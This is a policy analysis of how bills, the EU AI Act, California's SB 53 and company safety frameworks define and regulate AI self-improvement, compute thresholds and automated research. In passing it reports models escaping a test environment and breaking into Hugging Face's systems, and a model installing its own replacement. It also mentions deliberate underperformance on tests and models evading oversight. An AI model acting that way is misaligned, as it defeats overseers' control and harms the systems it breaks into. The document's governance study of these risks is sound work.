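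The word "capacity" also makes the self-modification trait much broader than the table suggests. The model in either laboratory can edit code, so it could edit its own scaffold if somebody gave it access to the files. In Irregular's experiments, a downloadable model given its own weights and some training tools produced and installed its own replacement. If a court counted everything a model could do with suitable tools, nearly every strong coding model would have the trait. The two traits would then be almost indistinguishable, because general programming skill would satisfy both.

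### Can a ban be vague?

A lawyer anticipated much of this trouble in a September 2025 LessWrong post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) She objected to proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. A court could be sure that a system violated such a ban only after it had caused extinction, when nobody would be left to enforce the law. She wanted the law to forbid the abilities that make extinction possible, and to punish companies for violations whatever they intended. Other laws already work this way. European data protection law, for example, allows fines for inadequate security even if no breach has occurred.

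The lawyer also responded to another LessWrong writer, TsviBT, who had asked whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem when the legal system uses them all the time. She argued that society can survive a mistaken verdict on whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about a dangerous AI. She also expected a ban to be modeled on the European Union's AI Act, which forbids marketing or using certain systems but does not stop companies from building them. She thought companies would then treat fines as a business expense and stay just within the law, as multinationals do with tax, and warned that a ban could end up "80% avoided".

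S. 5493 follows part of this advice. It forbids development as well as release, makes violations punishable by prison, and names precursor abilities. But its general definition of a precursor, anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, again depends on outcomes. Someone would have to predict a chain of future discoveries to know whether a feature of today's model qualifies.

The lawyer's model for a better definition is nuclear arms control, which uses precise figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the plutonium figure is not a legal limit on possession and the missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement between exporting countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as a yardstick for its inspections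 because somebody might make a bomb from that much. The figures are useful mainly because inspectors and customs officers can measure these quantities to decide what to examine more closely.

AI has no quantity as convenient as the weight of plutonium, which is the same whoever measures it. The post suggests thresholds, only as illustrations, for abilities such as copying itself without help, gaining resources on a large scale and systematically deceiving people. A tester can set tasks for each ability, but the result depends on the scaffold and on how hard the tester tries. The lawyer feared that, without better definitions, policymakers would fall back on limits to computing power, which companies would learn to work around. One reader replied that somebody should fund legal experts to work with AI researchers on a viable ban.

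Courts could also strike down a ban with prison sentences for vagueness, because American criminal laws must give people fair notice of what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that depended on whether a type of crime carried "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The justices saw no reliable way to estimate that risk or to tell how much of it was enough. A ban on AI that "could lead to" superintelligence raises both problems. The court did accept that juries can apply general standards of risk to what a defendant actually did, so the listed traits might survive even if the general definition did not.

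A vague ban could help slow AI development, because cautious companies will stay well away from a line they cannot locate. But it would have less effect on the researchers most willing to take risks, who are the most important to stop. It would also discourage harmless work, such as a university's study of small self-editing agents.

Although Marcus (2026) is a well-known critic of the AI industry, he opposed the ban in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* the day its sponsors announced it. He supports a new agency and would consider a temporary pause, but he thinks a permanent ban by one country is too broad and likely to leave the United States behind. He also thinks the ban is naive about how hard benchmarking is, and fears that authoritarians could exploit the rules. He prefers language from Anthony Aguirre that would allow more capable general systems only when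 developers can convince an independent authority that they have enough control over them. Narrow tools, and systems well below the current frontier, would be exempt from this requirement.

A licence of this kind still needs a rule for who must apply, and "well below the current frontier" moves whenever somebody releases a better model. But a mistake about that rule matters less, because a company that applies unnecessarily loses time and money, while one that misjudges a ban may cease to exist. A licence also shifts the burden of proof to the company, which must produce the evidence if it wants to continue. Under a ban, the government must show that a system has a forbidden trait, often with evidence that only the company holds. Khanna's bill, with its agency approval, is closer to this model than S. 5493 is. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a milder bill that would monitor self-improvement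 without banning it.

### Casar's "skinny bill"

In early November 2026, the day after METR published its finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, Casar posted "Ban RSI". Reason reports that he then proposed a "skinny bill" covering only recursive self-improvement. He called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican support. He said it would apply until people had better control of the situation, so it would presumably be temporary.

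A shorter bill could attract legislators who don't want a new cabinet department, and it wouldn't have to define superintelligence. But when an interviewer asked Casar how the ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493, which does not define recursive self-improvement. The six traits in that bill partly make up for the omission, but if a bill banned only recursive self-improvement, its scope would depend entirely on the definition. If Casar borrowed the trait about a system modifying its own functions, the company whose acceleration prompted his post could carry on almost unchanged. If he borrowed the research trait, he would face Schlangen's objection that today's models already have it.

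Two reports from California on 7 December show another approach. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) covers a legislative package with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill by state senator Josh Becker, which defines recursive self-improvement as AI systems building more capable successors. The bill would let that work continue but limit the share of computing power that the fastest-moving companies can devote to it, and make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. Inspectors would still have to decide which computing jobs count as self-improvement, but they would examine records of completed work instead of guessing what a model might lead to.

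## Laws that use computing power as the trigger: California and the European Union

California and the European Union already have laws that take effect when a model's training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes a fixed threshold. A developer can calculate this total from its own plans before training starts, whereas nobody can calculate whether a system "could lead to" superintelligence. But the total covers only some of the ways AI now improves AI.

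### The two thresholds

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a model with that much compute, or has begun training one and intends to use that much. A frontier developer must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk.

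The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the European market, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, limit its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

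The EU duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, still shows the chapter on general-purpose models as applying since August 2025. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

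### Why legislators chose compute

For the usual design of language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. Training a model with 10¹¹ weights on 10¹³ tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

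The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. At half their peak speed, 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips would perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations in about four weeks. An auditor who knew the chips and the dates could check the developer's figure without seeing the weights, the data or the training code.

Companies have to reserve chips well in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission therefore asks providers to estimate this compute before the main training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, even if training has not finished. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep monitoring the model's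 total compute.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, gives further reasons for using compute. Training with more compute costs more, so the duties fall on companies that can afford them. Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they are available only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. California's legislators similarly required the Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to favour simple ones that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify.

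Outside verification is still weak. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the results of the two methods, protecting whistleblowers and asking cloud companies what their customers' chips were doing, but note that regulators may lack the legal authority to demand cloud records. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes an open letter from November that urged the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about their compute.

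### Which operations count

The EU generally counts all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and its guidelines list what to include and leave out. SB 53 is much shorter on this point. It lists the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and does not mention generated data.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
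|---|---|---|
| Main training run (pre-training) | Counted | Counted |
| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted, probably with failed attempts | Counted, failed attempts not mentioned |
| Generating private synthetic data | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Generated samples that a filter discards | Counted if the data is private | Not mentioned |
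| Generating public synthetic data | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Tests of a finished model | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users after release | Not counted in itself | Not counted |

Changes to a scaffold add nothing to the computing total under either law, no matter how much they improve the system's abilities. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, could have run for years without bringing its model any closer to a threshold.

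Updates to the weights do count, but each one may be tiny. The EU guidelines treat every later version from the same provider as the same model, so the operations used for each update are added to the model's total. Suppose a model took 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train and each update takes 10²¹. With an update every five hours, like Cursor's, the model would reach the threshold after 1,000 updates, or about seven months. A provider whose model is above the threshold must also assess risks continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before key decisions. Continuous assessment suits a constantly changing model better than a single test before release.

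Cursor's method also makes training harder to separate from use, since customers' use supplies the training data. The guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, but they do not specify whether that includes compute used for work a customer has paid for.

The guidelines leave out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method. This made sense when people read the results and decided what to do next. If agents run the experiments and apply the lessons themselves, the exception, read literally, would no longer apply, and their compute would count under the general rule. The Commission probably did not write the phrase with research agents in mind, and a company could answer that a person had read the results. The guidelines also have no rule for dividing the compute when one experiment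 improves five models. Even so, a small change of wording could bring much of the compute that agents use for research into the EU's total.

### How filtering can push a model over the threshold

The EU's treatment of discarded data can decide whether a model passes the threshold. If the earlier model with 10¹¹ weights trains on 10¹³ tokens that another model of the same size generated, training takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Generating each token takes only about two operations per weight, because the generating model's weights don't change, so generating them all takes 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 8 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold.

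If a verifier accepts only one token in four, the company has to generate 4 × 10¹³ tokens to end up with 10¹³, which takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations. The guidelines count all of these operations, because the company had to generate the rejected tokens to get the accepted ones. The total is 1.4 × 10²⁵, so the company must notify the Commission. In this example, the model passes 10²⁵ whenever the verifier rejects more than half of the tokens.

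The total also depends on choices that make no difference to the finished model, or very little.

| How the company obtains its 10¹³ tokens | Generation that counts | EU total |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything it generates | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Keeps one token in four | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Keeps one in four, written by a model a tenth of the size | 0.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Keeps one in four and publishes everything it generated | None | 6 × 10²⁴ |
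| Discards three whole batches as failed experiments and keeps the fourth | 2 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |

A company could avoid the rule by publishing the data, but competitors could then train on it too. Relabelling the data wouldn't have that drawback. The guidelines exclude failed data-generation experiments whose results the company discards, so a company that threw out three-quarters of its data would have a reason to describe the rejected part as failed experiments. An inspector would need the generation logs to check whether that description was true.

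The guidelines also allow estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a company that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues doubt that regulators should count the generation of general-purpose synthetic data at all. The number of operations behind each accepted example varies with the strictness of the filter, and a company can store the data and use it for several models. They regard generation as closer to building a dataset than to training. Their argument has practical merit, but leaving generation out would make the EU's total less informative. In the strict-filter example, the company used more than half of the compute to produce data because better data makes a better model.

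California's omission would matter for larger models. If both models had ten times as many weights, training would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations and generation 8 × 10²⁵, which together exceed the law's threshold of 10²⁶. A developer could argue that SB 53 counts only the training operations, so the law does not cover the model.

### When someone else modifies the model

When one company modifies another's model, the EU has to decide which company is responsible for the result. Under the guidelines, the modifying company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1, a third is about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take 1,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed more than nine months.

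A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. A modifier that passes the limit with such a model takes on the duties for systemic risk and must notify the European Commission. The Commission reasons that the original provider cannot foresee the effects of such a large change. It made the limit proportional because the same amount of extra training data takes more compute on a larger model. It also concedes that few modifications currently reach the limit.

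The one-third rule is weak because small updates can have large effects, as the fine-tuning experiments showed. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports cases in which institutions quickly changed the abilities of downloadable models by fine-tuning them with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission's guidelines leave some room for such cases, because the underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication. But a company that stays far below the figure will probably assume it has no new duties.

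The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft of a federal law from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, has the same 10²⁶ threshold as SB 53. It uses two terms that are easy to confuse. A "material modification" is a significant change to a company's risk framework, not to its model. A "substantial modification" is a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature, that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The developer must then publish a new report.

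The definition of "substantial modification" gives nearly the opposite results from a compute count. A new scaffold that lets a model run for days without supervision could qualify as an added feature, although it takes no training. A weight update that makes the model much more capable might not qualify if the company offers the model to customers as before. The draft also counts compute used for "substantial modifications" toward the threshold, which makes little sense for a change like releasing weights. The draft lets the Commerce Department set criteria for both terms, which could clear up some of this.

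SB 53 adds to the confusion by using "material modifications" to mean changes to a model in its compute rule and changes to a developer's framework elsewhere. It requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model but leaves each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides whether a model meets that description.

### Models that stay inside the company

Automated research happens mostly before release, so a law that first applies when a model is sold may apply too late. SB 53 is the stronger of the two laws on this point. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews those risks before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment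 of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. These summaries are confidential, which gives companies less reason to withhold details.

The reports need not mention how fast the company's research is moving. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escapes control. A company whose AI had doubled the pace of its research would have to report the speed-up only if its own assessment treated it as a path to one of these outcomes.

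The revenue test leaves another gap. A well-funded laboratory could train a model with 10²⁶ operations and use it only to build a successor. Since the laboratory would sell nothing, it might have almost no revenue, and the duties on internal use would apply only if its affiliates' revenue brought the total over $500 million. It would still have to report critical safety incidents.

A provider's duties under the EU's AI Act depend on whether it places a model on the market. The guidelines extend this to internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A regulator could argue that a model that writes the training code for a commercial chatbot is essential to that product. The company could reply that the chatbot on sale runs without it. The Act's definition also excludes models used for research and development before they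 reach the market, which helps the company's case.

EU law applies more clearly when the company does plan to release the model. The model's lifecycle then legally begins with the main training run, and the provider must assess and limit its risks from that point on, including during months of internal use before the release.

This difference matters when a company uses distillation. Suppose it trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and keeps that model for itself. It then trains a smaller model for sale on the larger model's answers, which takes 7 × 10²⁴ operations, including generating the answers. The smaller model is below the EU's threshold because the larger model's training doesn't count, and the company can argue that it never placed the larger model on the market. In California, the larger model makes the company a frontier developer even if the company never releases it.

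The draft federal act resembles SB 53. Large developers would have to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally and how they manage the risks. According to the US House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary*, they would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to audit them and give it sufficient access to company materials. For three years, the draft would override state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, which could include much of SB 53.

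### Better algorithms and a fixed number

A fixed threshold corresponds to a higher level of ability every time somebody finds a better way to train. If efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, as in Cunningham and colleagues' GPT-2 comparison, an ability that requires 10²⁶ operations today would require 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. If AI doubled the pace of these discoveries, that drop would take about 15 months. The threshold would go out of date fastest when AI was contributing most to its own improvement.

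The law firm Linklaters' *Are we approaching the foothills of GenAI recursive self-improvement* says that gains from AI discovering better algorithms are harder to evaluate and regulate than compute. It adds that the AI Act provides for such gains by allowing the Commission to adjust the Act's threshold.

In 2024 the AI researcher Sara Hooker objected that smaller models often beat larger ones, that the thresholds lack a clear scientific basis, and that training compute ignores data quality. Erben and colleagues accept much of this, and add that training compute has become a weaker guide to ability as models do more of their reasoning while they answer. They defend compute as a way to choose which models to examine, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is. They think a threshold should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They would therefore raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵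 to 10²⁶, because the current one covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and would review it twice a year.

The leading companies have so far tended to use their efficiency gains to train larger models. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. A company that keeps increasing its compute at close to that rate will stay above the threshold however good its algorithms become. The threshold works less well for companies that follow a few years behind and match earlier frontier models with far less compute.

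A computing-power trigger can also miss a better model from a company the law already covers. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover its frontier models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If AI-run research produced a stronger model that took only 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train from scratch, the framework would not have to cover it.

A computing threshold used as a first filter needs a second stage to correct its mistakes, and only the EU has one. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model does not match the most advanced models, but it must supply the evidence and cannot use its safety measures as proof. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. In California, the Department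 of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature.

Neither stage covers the compute a company uses to run models. Erben and colleagues leave it out of the threshold because customers usually run the models, so the developer can't control it. In automated research, however, the developer runs the models itself. If it gives its research agents twice as many chips, their work may speed up considerably while the training compute of the model they use stays the same.

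One proposed check on companies' compute figures might detect self-improvement by accident. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, because the company may have left some out. Suppose two companies' models perform equally well, but one company reports 10²⁶ operations and the other 10²⁵. The second company may have hidden most of its training, or it may have found methods that need only a tenth of the compute. An investigator who ruled out hidden training would have good reason to ask how the company found those methods and how much of the work its AI had done.

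## Triggers based on research ability and pace: company thresholds and the monitoring bill

A count of training operations can't show whether people or AI agents found the methods that made a model better. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind address automated AI research directly. Each policy names a level of research ability, or a pace of progress, at which the company is supposed to take more precautions. A bill in Congress would have the federal government collect evidence on AI systems' research ability and how much AI research they do.

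### Anthropic's threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated research. One is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions.

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" that its models' overall abilities are improving at double the earlier rate. The doubling must hold against the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and against the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
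2. It must be plausible that automated research explains a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
3. Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute triples in a normal year and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, so effective compute grows ninefold. Over two such years, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9). If training compute still only triples in the faster year, better algorithms must provide the remaining factor of 27, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic gains (3 × 3 × 3). Algorithmic progress must therefore be three times as fast for overall progress to double.

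Test tasks no longer show whether a model is below the threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Anthropic now relies more on trends and estimates, which have the wide margins that METR found.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for the company's share sale. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had happened before. The third version announced the determination and based it on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier,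 Anthropic had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible because the system card's judgement covers a single model, while the determination concerns where the research is heading.

Cotra had reached a similar view earlier, on 6 November, concluding from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR thought it plausible that the company had done so by 15 July, although Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

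Counting expected progress lets a company act before benchmarks show that progress, but makes the decision harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted the forecasts for future models from METR's public report. In its filing, Anthropic does not identify the models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared in the prospectus because investors can sue over one that hides an important risk. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself.

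Once Anthropic crosses the threshold, its plan is to:

- pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-equipped attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats from staff or from models
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by looking at their internal workings
- get better at finding holes in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
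- publish its progress in risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

Some of this work began before the determination. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that on 6 October the company reached its goal for finding holes in its safeguards.

Nothing on the list slows the research. In the first version of the policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It now promises to delay in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all competitors with comparable models can make such an argument and Anthropic has fallen behind their standard. The company reasons that if only careful developers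 stop, the least careful ones will set the pace.

The November determination also exposed a gap in the rule on outside review. Anthropic must arrange a full review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If only future models will cross it, the company could argue that no current report needs a full review, even though its plan generally promises outside review.

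### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to develop a new generation of models to a fifth of its 2024 length for several months.

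A company that had doubled its pace would need to multiply that pace by another two and a half to reach OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore have identical research operations, and only Anthropic would have crossed its threshold.

OpenAI has tested self-improvement with tasks such as reproducing published AI papers and repeating code changes its engineers had made. In February 2026, it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex, the model it called "instrumental in creating itself", had not reached the High level for self-improvement. Helping to debug a training run evidently falls well short of that level.

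OpenAI attaches stricter consequences to its levels than Anthropic does. It does not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. An essay on the GreaterWrong forum, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that the framework never defines the safeguards a Critical model would need. The essay also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement.

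OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that a threshold can change what a laboratory does. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI had early evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and its models had recently escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold and kept many Astra jobs stopped until it could move them to more secure systems. New monitoring used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical, for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

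OpenAI has announced that it will revise the framework. The company's goals also bring it closer to the Critical level for self-improvement. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* listed an automated AI researcher and ways for people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop" among its main goals.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework likewise has one level for pace and one for ability. A model reaches the pace level if Google has used it to make AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, and the ability level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at comparable cost. A model at either level needs a safety case, a structured argument that its risks are acceptable, before Google releases it or uses it on a large scale internally. Google has tested Gemini models on RE-Bench,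 a set of research engineering tasks from METR that human experts have also attempted. In its October report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google found no significant overall acceleration, which implies that it did not think the model had reached the pace level.

| Company | Pace that crosses the line | Ability that crosses the line | Main consequence | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Replaces all research staff at competitive cost | Security, logging, alignment checks, reviewed reports | Crossed, on expected progress |
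| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times the 2024 rate for several months | Superhuman research scientist | Safeguards during development | Only Critical designation announced by September was for cybersecurity |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster than before, without a number | Replaces any team that improves algorithms | Safety case before release or wide internal use | No significant acceleration in October |

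California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the risk frameworks they publish, but that may not make these thresholds enforceable. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for manipulation and for loss of control, but has no separate tier for self-improvement.

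### How Anthropic reworded its threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher was dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that confidently ruling out that level was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

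Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, although the company concedes that an earlier or more easily measured one "may be sensible".

The rewritten policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". This could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is much harder to meet. Its employees' informal estimate of a twelvefold speed-up in October would have been six times the productivity threshold, while METR estimated only about a twofold speed-up in progress.

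Anthropic's revision of 8 July also excluded the case in which AI only makes up for the growing difficulty of new discoveries, because progress might then continue at its old rate without accelerating. The change took effect a week before 15 July, the date for which the company's August risk report assessed its models.

Anthropic gave a reason for each change and declared that it had met the threshold four months after the last one, so the edits did not postpone that declaration indefinitely. But the company alone decided what the threshold meant while its own models were approaching it. Anthropic also wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Legislators would face the same difficulty and could not fix a poor definition overnight, though they could let a regulator adjust the details after public consultation.

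### The Monitoring Act, clause by clause

In July 2026 more than 1,300 of the companies' employees, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, presented their bill as a direct response to the statement (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). They also cited the Hugging Face break-in, which no federal agency had known about in advance.

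The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which is barely three pages long, would amend the law governing the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a federal agency whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models with their developers' consent.

The bill would require NIST to assess trends in what AI systems can do, including their ability to do AI research autonomously, using company disclosures and any other information NIST has. The bill sets no deadline for the assessment and does not require NIST to publish it or send it to Congress.

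Under the bill, NIST could sign an agreement to test a frontier model before release only if the developer agreed to disclose, on request, how much it had used AI to develop that model. The bill's first example of such information is any metric the developer keeps "in the ordinary course of business", so nobody would have to build a new measuring system. However, companies would submit different figures, and a company that stopped keeping an unfavorable metric would have nothing to disclose under that example.

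**Work without human review.** NIST could also request an estimate of how much AI had done "without human review", along with the method behind the estimate. This is more relevant than the share of code written by AI, but the bill does not define review. Suppose agents run 1,000 experiments and an employee reads 100 of the results carefully and approves the rest unread. The company could report that 90% of the experiments had no human review, or 0% if it counts unread approval as review. The description of the method should show which definition the company used, so this modest requirement may be the most useful of the three.

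Every evaluation under such an agreement would have to test whether the model can conduct AI research on its own. The bill leaves the choice of tasks to NIST, which could replace them as models improve.

The bill uses evidence of both what a model can do and what the company uses AI for. Its weakness is that a company has obligations only if it enters an agreement, which it is free to refuse. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports Harrigan's assurance that testing would stay voluntary and quotes neither sponsor describing a new mandate. If the new terms deterred a company from agreeing, NIST would learn less than it does now. The terms apply to agreements that NIST enters into, so existing ones could presumably continue unchanged.

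The agreements cover testing before deployment, and the disclosures concern the model under test, so a company that kept its best model for internal research might never have to discuss it. The bill also sets no threshold and no consequence. If a developer reported that AI had done 95% of the work on a new model without review, NIST could record the figure, and the developer could still release the model the next day.

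Even so, several years of such records would give legislators a series of figures from before and after a change of pace, which they now lack. METR had to reconstruct Anthropic's earlier pace, and its estimate depended heavily on the baseline.

### Proposals to limit the pace

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes much further. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such limits would apply to every way of improving a model, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

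Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the length of tasks that models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double five times in 18 months, a 32-fold increase. The regulator would also need a capability measure that didn't saturate in the meantime.

The leading companies now support some limit of this kind, at least in principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, and a broader effort to pace the frontier. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each successive threshold, developers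 would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing.

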